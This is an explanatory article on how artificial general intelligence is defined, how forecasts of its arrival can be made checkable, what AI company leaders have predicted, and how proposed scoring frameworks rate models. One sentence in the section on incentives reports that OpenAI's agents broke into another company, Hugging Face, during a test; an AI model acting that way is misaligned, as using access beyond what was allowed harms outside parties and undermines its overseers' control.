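# Artificial general intelligence around 2030: definitions, tests of arrival and forecasts

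## What does a forecast of AGI or transformative AI predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Several AI companies say they intend to build one, though there is no agreed test for AGI and no agreed definition more precise than this. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

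Forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive differ by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, count leaders of AI laboratories among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. In a large survey of AI researchers that they review, the forecast probability of a related milestone does not reach 50% until the 2040s. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast the technology will advance, and the rest comes from people using the same term for different events.

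### Where the two terms come from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and automated armies would set off an arms race, and he used the term for the machines that would take over the human part of the work. An AGI had to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could replace people at jobs like running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

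The people who popularized the term had never read him. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it, and said in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the phrase lacked pizazz but was the best available. He has also pointed out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

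The dates are a little uncertain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, puts the coinage in 2001 and the book in 2007, while Goertzel remembers the book appearing in 2005. The book's definition, which matters more than the dates, required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. It didn't mention human beings or jobs. AGI therefore had two meanings almost from the start. A machine with no self-understanding could meet Gubrud's definition by running the mine, and a flexible learner well below human level could arguably meet the book's.

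Transformative AI has a different origin. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted a term for deciding how much money and attention AI deserved, and for that purpose what mattered was the size of the consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition first: AI that sets off a change at least as momentous as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then gave a more detailed one, which a system could satisfy in any of three ways:

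- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of world wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as a sufficiently advanced surveillance or weapons system might be.

Karnofsky said that neither definition strictly implies the other. He meant "transformative AI" to be looser than AGI in one respect, since a system could transform the world through a few domains while lacking many human abilities. The bar is still very high. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress that it meant something far larger than what people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "fourth industrial revolution". In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative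 AI by 2036.

If a technology is defined by its effects, whether a system qualifies depends partly on the world around it. Suppose a system finished in 2028 would need fifteen years to remake the economy, but a better one finished in 2030 does it in three. A forecaster who gives a date has to decide which system was the transformative AI and whether it arrived in 2028, 2030 or 2033, because the rough definition doesn't settle either question.

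### Four families of definition

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use, and there are others. Most fall into four groups, according to what must be true for the term to apply.

- Human-like cognition: the system matches people's mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and learning, whatever anyone uses it for.
- Paid work: the system can do the tasks that people earn money for, at a stated quality and sometimes a stated cost.
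- Automation of research: the system can carry out AI research, or science in general, with little or no human help.
- Effect on society: something large has changed in the world, such as the rate of economic growth, and AI is the cause.

These families of definitions overlap. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes both a research clause and a paid-work clause. Some writers treat autonomy, meaning the ability to pursue a goal without a human specifying the method, as a family of its own, while others treat it as a side condition.

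Definitions in the same family can also require different levels of performance. "Human level" can mean the level of a typical adult, a typical worker in the trade, or the best specialist alive. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a short briefing from a research group that tests AI systems, reports that AGI commonly means AI that matches or exceeds humans on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a narrower definition, in which AI takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last for months.

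Even technical terms are defined in different ways. Karnofsky quotes a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In the later surveys by the research group AI Impacts, HLMI means that unaided machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second definition is much harder to meet, and Sarma and colleagues use both in one report.

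### Capability, deployment, social change

Two people can agree on the definition and still be dating different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or workflows contain that capability. The third begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance of power between states, on a significant scale. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report and its authors checked the result, so the framework is a better reason to consult it than its second-hand figures.)

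Their example is an AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Suppose a company finishes a system in late 2029 that can do nearly any desk job. It spends a year on safety tests and on speeding up its own research, then starts selling access. Customers need time to reorganise their offices, and professional licensing and liability rules slow adoption in hospitals and law firms. Employment figures don't move until 2046. Both forecasts would be right, because the researcher was predicting when the system would be built and the economist when it would affect employment.

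That only shows that the two predictions can both be true. If the economist says 2045 because no such system will exist before then, the two predictions conflict. The fifteen-year lag also needs its own evidence. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came decades after the first adoption. They also give reasons to doubt the comparison: software reaches users almost instantly over the internet, ChatGPT spread very fast, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own rollout.

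Which stage matters depends on the reader's purpose. For someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, the first stage matters most, because a dangerous capability can cause harm before any product launch. A ministry planning retraining schemes can focus on the third.

### What a usable forecast has to state

A forecast that anyone can check needs a date, an event, a stage, a judge, a probability and any condition attached to it. A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has all of these. The institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments).

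The event is an AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The event counts as having happened once more than half the panellists agree that it has. The median expert put the probability of that before 2100 at 80%. If it does happen, the median expert's year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

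A median date is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. It may not be the year they think most likely, and they give the event an equal chance of happening later or never. For a group, "the median expert" is the one whose answer falls in the middle when all the answers are put in order. A conditional median assumes that something else is true, in this case that the event happens before 2100.

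The condition is easy to leave out when quoting the forecast, and leaving it out changes the prediction. If the event has an 80% chance of happening at all, a conditional median of 2050 means a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not the 50% that readers would naturally infer from "median 2050". The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). A straight line between the panel's 2050 and 2065 figures puts that at about 2057, roughly seven years after the conditional median. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

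Many forecasters also assume, without saying so, that there will be no major war, no collapse in investment and no government ban on training larger models. Someone who thinks a ban is likely could give a much later date even if they agree with these forecasters about the technology.

The judge matters as much as the event, and forecasting sites have to be very explicit about it. They publish resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when an event has happened. An early version of a question on one such site, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single unified system that could do four things:

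- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

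A credible statement from the developers could settle the matter. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would vote. The date used was that of the system's first public description, even if the ruling came later.

Metaculus's four-test question is specific, but a system could pass all four tests and be useless in an office. Metaculus has since retitled it to ask about "weakly general" AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds a similar mismatch in a Metaculus definition of AGI that includes robotics. The definition may be too strict, because a system could do remote jobs or help with science while robots lag behind. It is also too loose, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas.

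The Forecasting Research Institute's question comes closer to what people care about, but it depends on a vote about a very broad claim. The institute also words the event inconsistently. In a footnote to the same post, it describes the event as a commercial system beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the question's 90th percentile.

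### Benchmarks, saturation and harnesses

Much of the evidence about the first stage comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation is good evidence that systems can do the tasks in the benchmark, but poor evidence about anything it doesn't test. A high score can also mean that the answers were in the training data, which is why Burnell and colleagues want private test sets that developers have never seen.

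If a forecast depends on a benchmark score, its rules must state which harnesses count. A harness is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so without such a rule two forecasters could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Burnell and colleagues liken crediting the model with this difference to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its parts and because the whole system is what people will use. That seems right for predicting deployment.

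### "AGI in two years", in three precise forms

Suppose someone says on 7 October 2026 that AGI is two years away. Here are three things they might mean, with probabilities and thresholds invented as examples.

1. There is a 50% chance that by 7 October 2028 some developer will have, at least internally, a system that can do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, months-long projects included. Outside evaluators with full access decide.
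2. If no government halts the training of leading models before then, there is a 50% chance that by the same date a system on public sale will meet the Forecasting Research Institute's ability and cost criteria. More than half of its panel must agree.
3. There is a 50% chance that by the same date employment in mainly non-physical occupations in the United States will be 10% below its level of October 2026. A panel of labour economists, chosen in advance, must attribute most of the fall to AI.

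If a company builds the system in 2028 and keeps it for its own research, the first event happens but the other two may not. If the company sells it at twenty times the cost of a human worker, the second event still doesn't happen, because the price is too high. If governments halt training in 2027, the second forecast is void rather than wrong, but the first still applies and will probably turn out wrong. And if cheap, narrow tools eliminate enough call-centre, bookkeeping and junior programming jobs, the third event happens without AGI.

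"AGI in two years" also leaves out the probability, which could be 50% or 95%. If AGI had not arrived by October 2028, that would be unsurprising for a 50% forecast but a serious failure for a 95% one.

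## What do the heads of AI companies mean by AGI, and when do they expect it?

The heads of the leading American AI companies mean different things by AGI, and the dates they have given for it, or for something close to it, range from 2025 to 2035. Sam Altman's OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to do paid work. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, means a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, means one smarter than the smartest person. Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has offered neither a fixed definition nor a date.

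### OpenAI's charter, clause by clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter, a short statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Company executives have since used other definitions, but the charter's wording has not changed, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes "highly autonomous" to mean that the system can work without a human directing every action. It is unclear how long the system must be able to do this. Software that closes a company's monthly accounts might work alone for an hour or two, but an accountant's job goes on for years, with clients who change their minds and mistakes that surface months later. METR's definition avoids this ambiguity by requiring months-long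 projects. The charter also uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might qualify, which the early Metaculus question would have ruled out.

"Outperform humans" is as vague as "human level", since it could mean outperforming the typical worker or the best one. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, raised the same problem with that phrase in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. She asked which humans it meant, at what tasks, and with what tools. The charter also sets no price limit, so a system that did the accountant's job better at ten times her salary would count, though hardly anyone would buy it.

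"Most" in the charter's definition could mean most tasks, most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. Desk jobs tend to pay more per hour than manual ones, so desk work makes up a larger share of wages than of hours. The choice of measure determines whether AGI needs robots. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so software alone could qualify only if desk work makes up more than half the total on the chosen measure.

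Johnson objects mainly to the phrase "economically valuable". What counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward, and she thinks the phrase favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. The phrase is also hard to apply in practice, because a job loses much of its economic value once machines can do it cheaply. If AI makes translation almost free, translation shrinks as a share of valuable work, and what remains is increasingly the work that machines do badly. A forecaster would have to fix the list of jobs at some date, and the charter doesn't give one.

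It names no judge, either, which mattered a good deal while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on whether it had reached AGI.

### Altman, from "we know how to build AGI" to "marketing term"

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also suggested that AGI might arrive during the American presidential term that ends in January 2029, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of TIME's coverage.

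He was already calling AGI "a very sloppy term" in a Bloomberg interview published that same month, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. He said that some people would apply the term to each of the five levels on OpenAI's scale, which runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. A few weeks earlier he had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath compared that with OpenAI's claim, made nearly two years earlier, that AGI could "elevate humanity".

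When rumours spread later in January 2025 that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman denied it and told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

That summer he said that an AGI ought to keep learning after release, a requirement that isn't in the charter. He called the newly released GPT-5 "generally intelligent" (The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates*, 2025) but said it did not learn in this way. In a CNBC appearance the same summer, he said AGI was "not a super-useful term", one of several remarks that Fortune (2025) took as a sign that enthusiasm for AGI was cooling across the industry. In late 2025 he said on the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined" AGI and suggested it might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. His company had published a definition seven years earlier, so he may have meant that nobody had made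 it precise enough to check, which would be fair.

In 2026 Sam Altman's statements came closer to claiming that AGI had arrived, but they also became less clear. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would take a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. The Verge's note on the profile, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, reports both remarks. In February, at a summit in India, he said superintelligence could be about two years away. NDTV presented this as a forecast of AGI by 2028, although "superintelligence" usually means AI well beyond human level.

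By August he expected AGI much sooner, telling TIME that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, estimated that OpenAI was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Even if one did, the figure wouldn't show when AGI would arrive, since the last fifth could take longer than everything before it.

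The model Altman had in mind was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. He expected it to be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", and called that "a very AGI-like thing" at a preview that Axios (2026) described. Around the same time he told the Sources podcast that AGI was a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", that declaring it would have no significance, and that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He said people at OpenAI talked more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence. (His colleague Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less reluctant, and suggested at the Astra launch that the "AGI era" had begun.)

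Altman's date therefore moved from January 2029 at the latest to the end of 2026, while his standard changed from outperforming humans at most paid work, as in OpenAI's charter, to continuous learning and then to invention. The August forecast also depends on his own opinion. If he announces in December that OpenAI has a system he considers AGI, the forecast will have come true, but that won't show whether the system outperforms humans at most paid work.

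### Amodei's "powerful AI"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and government, Amodei explains that he finds "AGI" imprecise and thinks it has picked up too much science fiction and hype. He prefers "powerful AI" or "expert-level science and engineering". In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman the following month, he compared AGI to the word "supercomputer" in the 1990s, when computers kept getting faster but there was no particular day on which they became supercomputers.

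By powerful AI he means something like today's language models, possibly with a different design, that has these properties:

- In pure intelligence it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
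- It can take on a task that needs hours, days or weeks, go off and do it, and ask for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could design new ones for itself.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
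- Those copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This definition requires far more skill than the charter's, since a system could outperform most workers without matching a Nobel Prize winner. In other ways it is easier to meet. A system could have every property on the list before it had replaced any workers, and the robots it controls wouldn't need to be good at physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms.

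The last two properties depend on hardware as well as intelligence. A company might have a sufficiently intelligent model but too few chips to run a million copies of it. Amodei doesn't say whether that would still count as powerful AI, and he gives no threshold for "most relevant fields", so his list works better as a description than as criteria for resolving a forecast.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might also take much longer. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he wrote that the country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in a submission that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two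 years away, though it could also be considerably further off.

Some critics accuse him of always keeping the date the same distance away. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August 2023, he said that something "kind of human level" could be two or three years away, and eighteen months later the wait still seemed to be about two years. But the two forecasts were for different events. In 2023 he meant a model that would seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation, which a model can manage long before it can do a Nobel laureate's work. The criticism is stronger from 2024 onwards, when he kept the standard fixed. Even then, the dates have slipped by a year or so at most, and his cautious wording allows for that. Anthropic's submission will be easier to judge because it gives a firm date of "late 2026 or early 2027".

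### Hassabis's shrinking range

Hassabis has the steadiest definition of the group. For him, AGI has to match everything the mind can do, "not just some of our capabilities but all of them", in the words of a Wall Street Journal profile that Mint republished as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He also appears to mean the best that human minds have done. One challenge he proposes is to rediscover Einstein's 1905 results from what people knew in 1901, a test very few humans could have passed.

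Hassabis's dates have moved a lot. In May 2023 he told a conference that AGI could be "just a few years" away, or might perhaps arrive within a decade (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In December 2025 he told Axios five to ten years. In January 2026 he stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, in a conversation with Amodei at Davos that the World Economic Forum published as a podcast.

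After that the range shrank every couple of months. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. In May he estimated about 2030. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives this estimate as "around 2030, or possibly even sooner", and NDTV gives it as 2029 or 2030. Both reports came from the same round of interviews, so the one-year difference matters little. In June he told an audience at Stanford three to five years, give or take one. By October his estimate was two to three years, and he told the Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

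Counted from the date of each interview, his earlier range of five to ten years ran from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, and his newer range of two to three years runs from October 2028 to October 2029. In ten months the near end moved about two years earlier and the far end about six, so the main change is that he no longer expects a long delay.

Hassabis's reason for shortening his forecast is less clear. Tom's Guide attributes the change to progress in AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview, points to his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which hopes to start its first human trial soon. Progress in drug design would be weak evidence that AGI is near under a definition that requires every human ability. In April Hassabis listed continuous learning, memory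 and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, and the October profile doesn't report that anyone has solved them.

### Musk and Zuckerberg

When he launched xAI in 2023, Musk predicted "full AGI" by 2029, a forecast that METR cites in its briefing. In April 2024 he brought this forward, saying that if AGI meant "smarter than the smartest human", it would probably come "next year, within two years", meaning in 2025 or by the spring of 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he implied that it had not come in 2025, saying that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

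His definition is ambiguous because nobody is the smartest human at everything. The system might have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, or it might only have to beat one exceptional person on some overall measure. AI could meet these two standards years apart.

Zuckerberg told The Verge in January 2024 that Meta would try to build general intelligence. He had no short definition of it, put most weight on breadth, and gave no timeline. In a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote about superintelligence instead, saying that it was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive for the path the technology takes. The remark about the decade is a claim about when the important choices will be made and could be true even if superintelligence arrived in 2040, though people sometimes count it as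 a prediction for 2030.

### The predictions side by side

The last column shows the position in late October 2026.

| Speaker | Date of statement | What would arrive | Forecast year | Has the year passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | By January 2029 | No |
| Altman | February 2026 | Superintelligence | About 2028 | No |
| Altman | August 2026 | A system Altman would consider AGI | By the end of 2026 | No |
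| Amodei | August 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated human in an hour's talk | 2025 or 2026 | Yes, by August 2026 |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | No, it is only an earliest date |
| Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | No |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest | No |
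| Hassabis | May 2023 | Human-level AI | Within "a few years", or by 2033 | No |
| Hassabis | December 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 | No |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | The same | About 2030 | No |
| Hassabis | June 2026 | The same | 2029 to 2031 | No |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The same | 2028 or 2029 | No |
| Musk | 2023 | "Full AGI", without a definition | 2029 | No |
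| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or early 2026 | Yes |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | 2026, or 2027 at the latest | No |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Superintelligence, without a definition | None | Not applicable |

Only two of these forecasts have reached their deadlines. Current models can arguably manage the hour-long conversation that Amodei predicted, but Musk's forecast of AI smarter than the smartest human was wrong. Two results are very little evidence for judging whether company leaders are good forecasters, and they cover the easiest event in the table and one of the hardest. At least three more forecasts fall due by the end of 2027.

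### Do short dates pay?

One objection to these claims is that the people making them make money when others believe them. Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the idea of AGI helps OpenAI attract investment, sell to businesses, market itself and recruit staff. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman in Information Age that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, but thought it "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which has to "achieve" it to keep raising money. At the time, investors valued the company at more than $852 billion and it was preparing to go public. Sceptics also point to Musk's record at Tesla, where since 2015 he has repeatedly promised fully self-driving cars within a year or so.

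AI companies have a real incentive to say AGI is close, but it doesn't predict their leaders' statements very well. Google had as much to gain from excitement about AGI as anyone, yet in December 2025 Hassabis was saying it was five to ten years away, while Amodei was talking about 2026 or 2027. Hassabis also held these beliefs before there was money in them. When he pitched DeepMind to venture capitalists in 2010, with a plan to solve intelligence first and then everything else, "people were quite confused", he recalled in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) wrote up. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but no evidence that his forecasts are accurate. People who think AGI is close are more likely to found AGI companies, so we would expect the leaders of these companies to forecast early dates even if nobody were raising money.

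Their defenders point out that they see systems the rest of us can't, which does help them forecast the near future. When Altman told TIME that AGI would arrive by the end of the year, he had been working with Astra, and the magazine's reporters had watched 16 of its agents divide up a research-level mathematics problem and assemble a possible proof. Outsiders got the model about a week after the interview. But a lead of weeks or months helps much less with a forecast about 2029, because even people at Google DeepMind haven't seen that year's models. For dates that far off, insiders mostly extrapolate from trends that outsiders can also see, though they have better information about the latest data points.

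Some of the same people are also asking for a slowdown, which makes it less likely that their forecasts are just marketing. Amodei argued for one in September 2026, and Altman said he agreed. Altman told Axios that progress on alignment and safety would now set the industry's pace, and Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports him as saying that safety has to determine the company's speed, ahead of business pressure. Talk of danger can also be advertising, since it implies that the product is powerful. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes. Still, Altman was speaking weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, which gave him reason to sound careful regardless of when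 he expects AGI.

Heads of AI companies can have motives besides money for giving short dates. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He has no commercial reason to want that attention, and seeking it may well be a public service, but it pushes his public statements toward shorter dates, as a sales pitch would. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he stepped back from the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist. Two months later he gave his shortest date yet.

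Incentives probably distort company leaders' definitions of AGI more than their forecast dates. A leader who changes a date has to do so publicly, and critics will quote the old one. Changing the definition is easier, especially for a term as vague as AGI. OpenAI could miss its date under its charter's definition but meet it under Altman's, and the company would presumably choose which definition to cite.

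## Can general intelligence be scored against human abilities?

A numerical definition is harder to swap for another than one that rests on a chief executive's opinion. Since 2023, researchers have tried to write one by comparing AI systems with people, one ability at a time. Google DeepMind proposed a set of ranked levels and, later, a profile of percentiles. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, combined the abilities into a single score, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%, but almost the same results give about 24% when a different kind of average is used.

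### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI. All of them covered the breadth of a system's abilities, but some left out how good those abilities were. The paper's own framework, developed at DeepMind, rates both by classing a system as narrow or general and placing its performance at one of six levels.

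| Level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
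| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, and rated them Emerging AGI overall. They think Competent AGI best matches many older definitions. They match OpenAI's charter to the Exceptional level, two levels above Competent, which is a demanding reading of "outperform humans".

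Morris and colleagues also differ from the charter in deliberately leaving autonomy out of their definition. They give it a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts by itself. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. A hospital could use an Expert-level system only to answer doctors' questions. For similar reasons, a system counts as AGI in this framework once it has shown that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

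Morris and colleagues don't provide a test. They don't list the tasks that make up generality or settle whether some of them, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage of the tasks but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too, and they leave the exact figure to future research. They describe their placement of the example systems as approximate.

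Even the precise part of the framework is easy to misapply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI, which is measured against the median skilled adult. The two standards are far apart in programming, because the median human can't program at all, while the median skilled programmer can do it for a living.

### One score out of 100

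Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make that measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face, at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this scheme, explicitly or not.

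Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each 10 points and divided those points among narrower abilities. They adapted tasks from the tests that psychologists give people. An evaluator tries the tasks on an AI system, judges how much of each ability the system has and adds up the points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
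| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems ranging from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
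| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, two of them because it couldn't process images or sound. GPT-5 scored zero in only one, long-term memory storage, which covers things like remembering yesterday's conversation or the plot of a film seen last weekend. Within other domains, it got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, neither of the 2 points for visual reasoning, and no points on seven of the ten speed tests.

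The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, and evaluators can rephrase a question to check whether a model has merely seen it before. But two evaluators may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether an evaluator's judgement is reasonable.

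The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is for a model from August 2025, not the best systems of 2026. In October 2025, the team thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year is almost over, but nobody can check the prediction without newer scores.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

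Two systems could both average 60% on these tests with very different abilities. One might score 60% in every domain. The other might score 100% in six domains and 0% in the other four, so it might write, calculate and reason perfectly but be unable to see, hear, hold a list in mind or remember yesterday.

That average is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The first system, with ten scores of 60%, still gets 60%. The second, with six scores of 100% and four of 0%, gets 0%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

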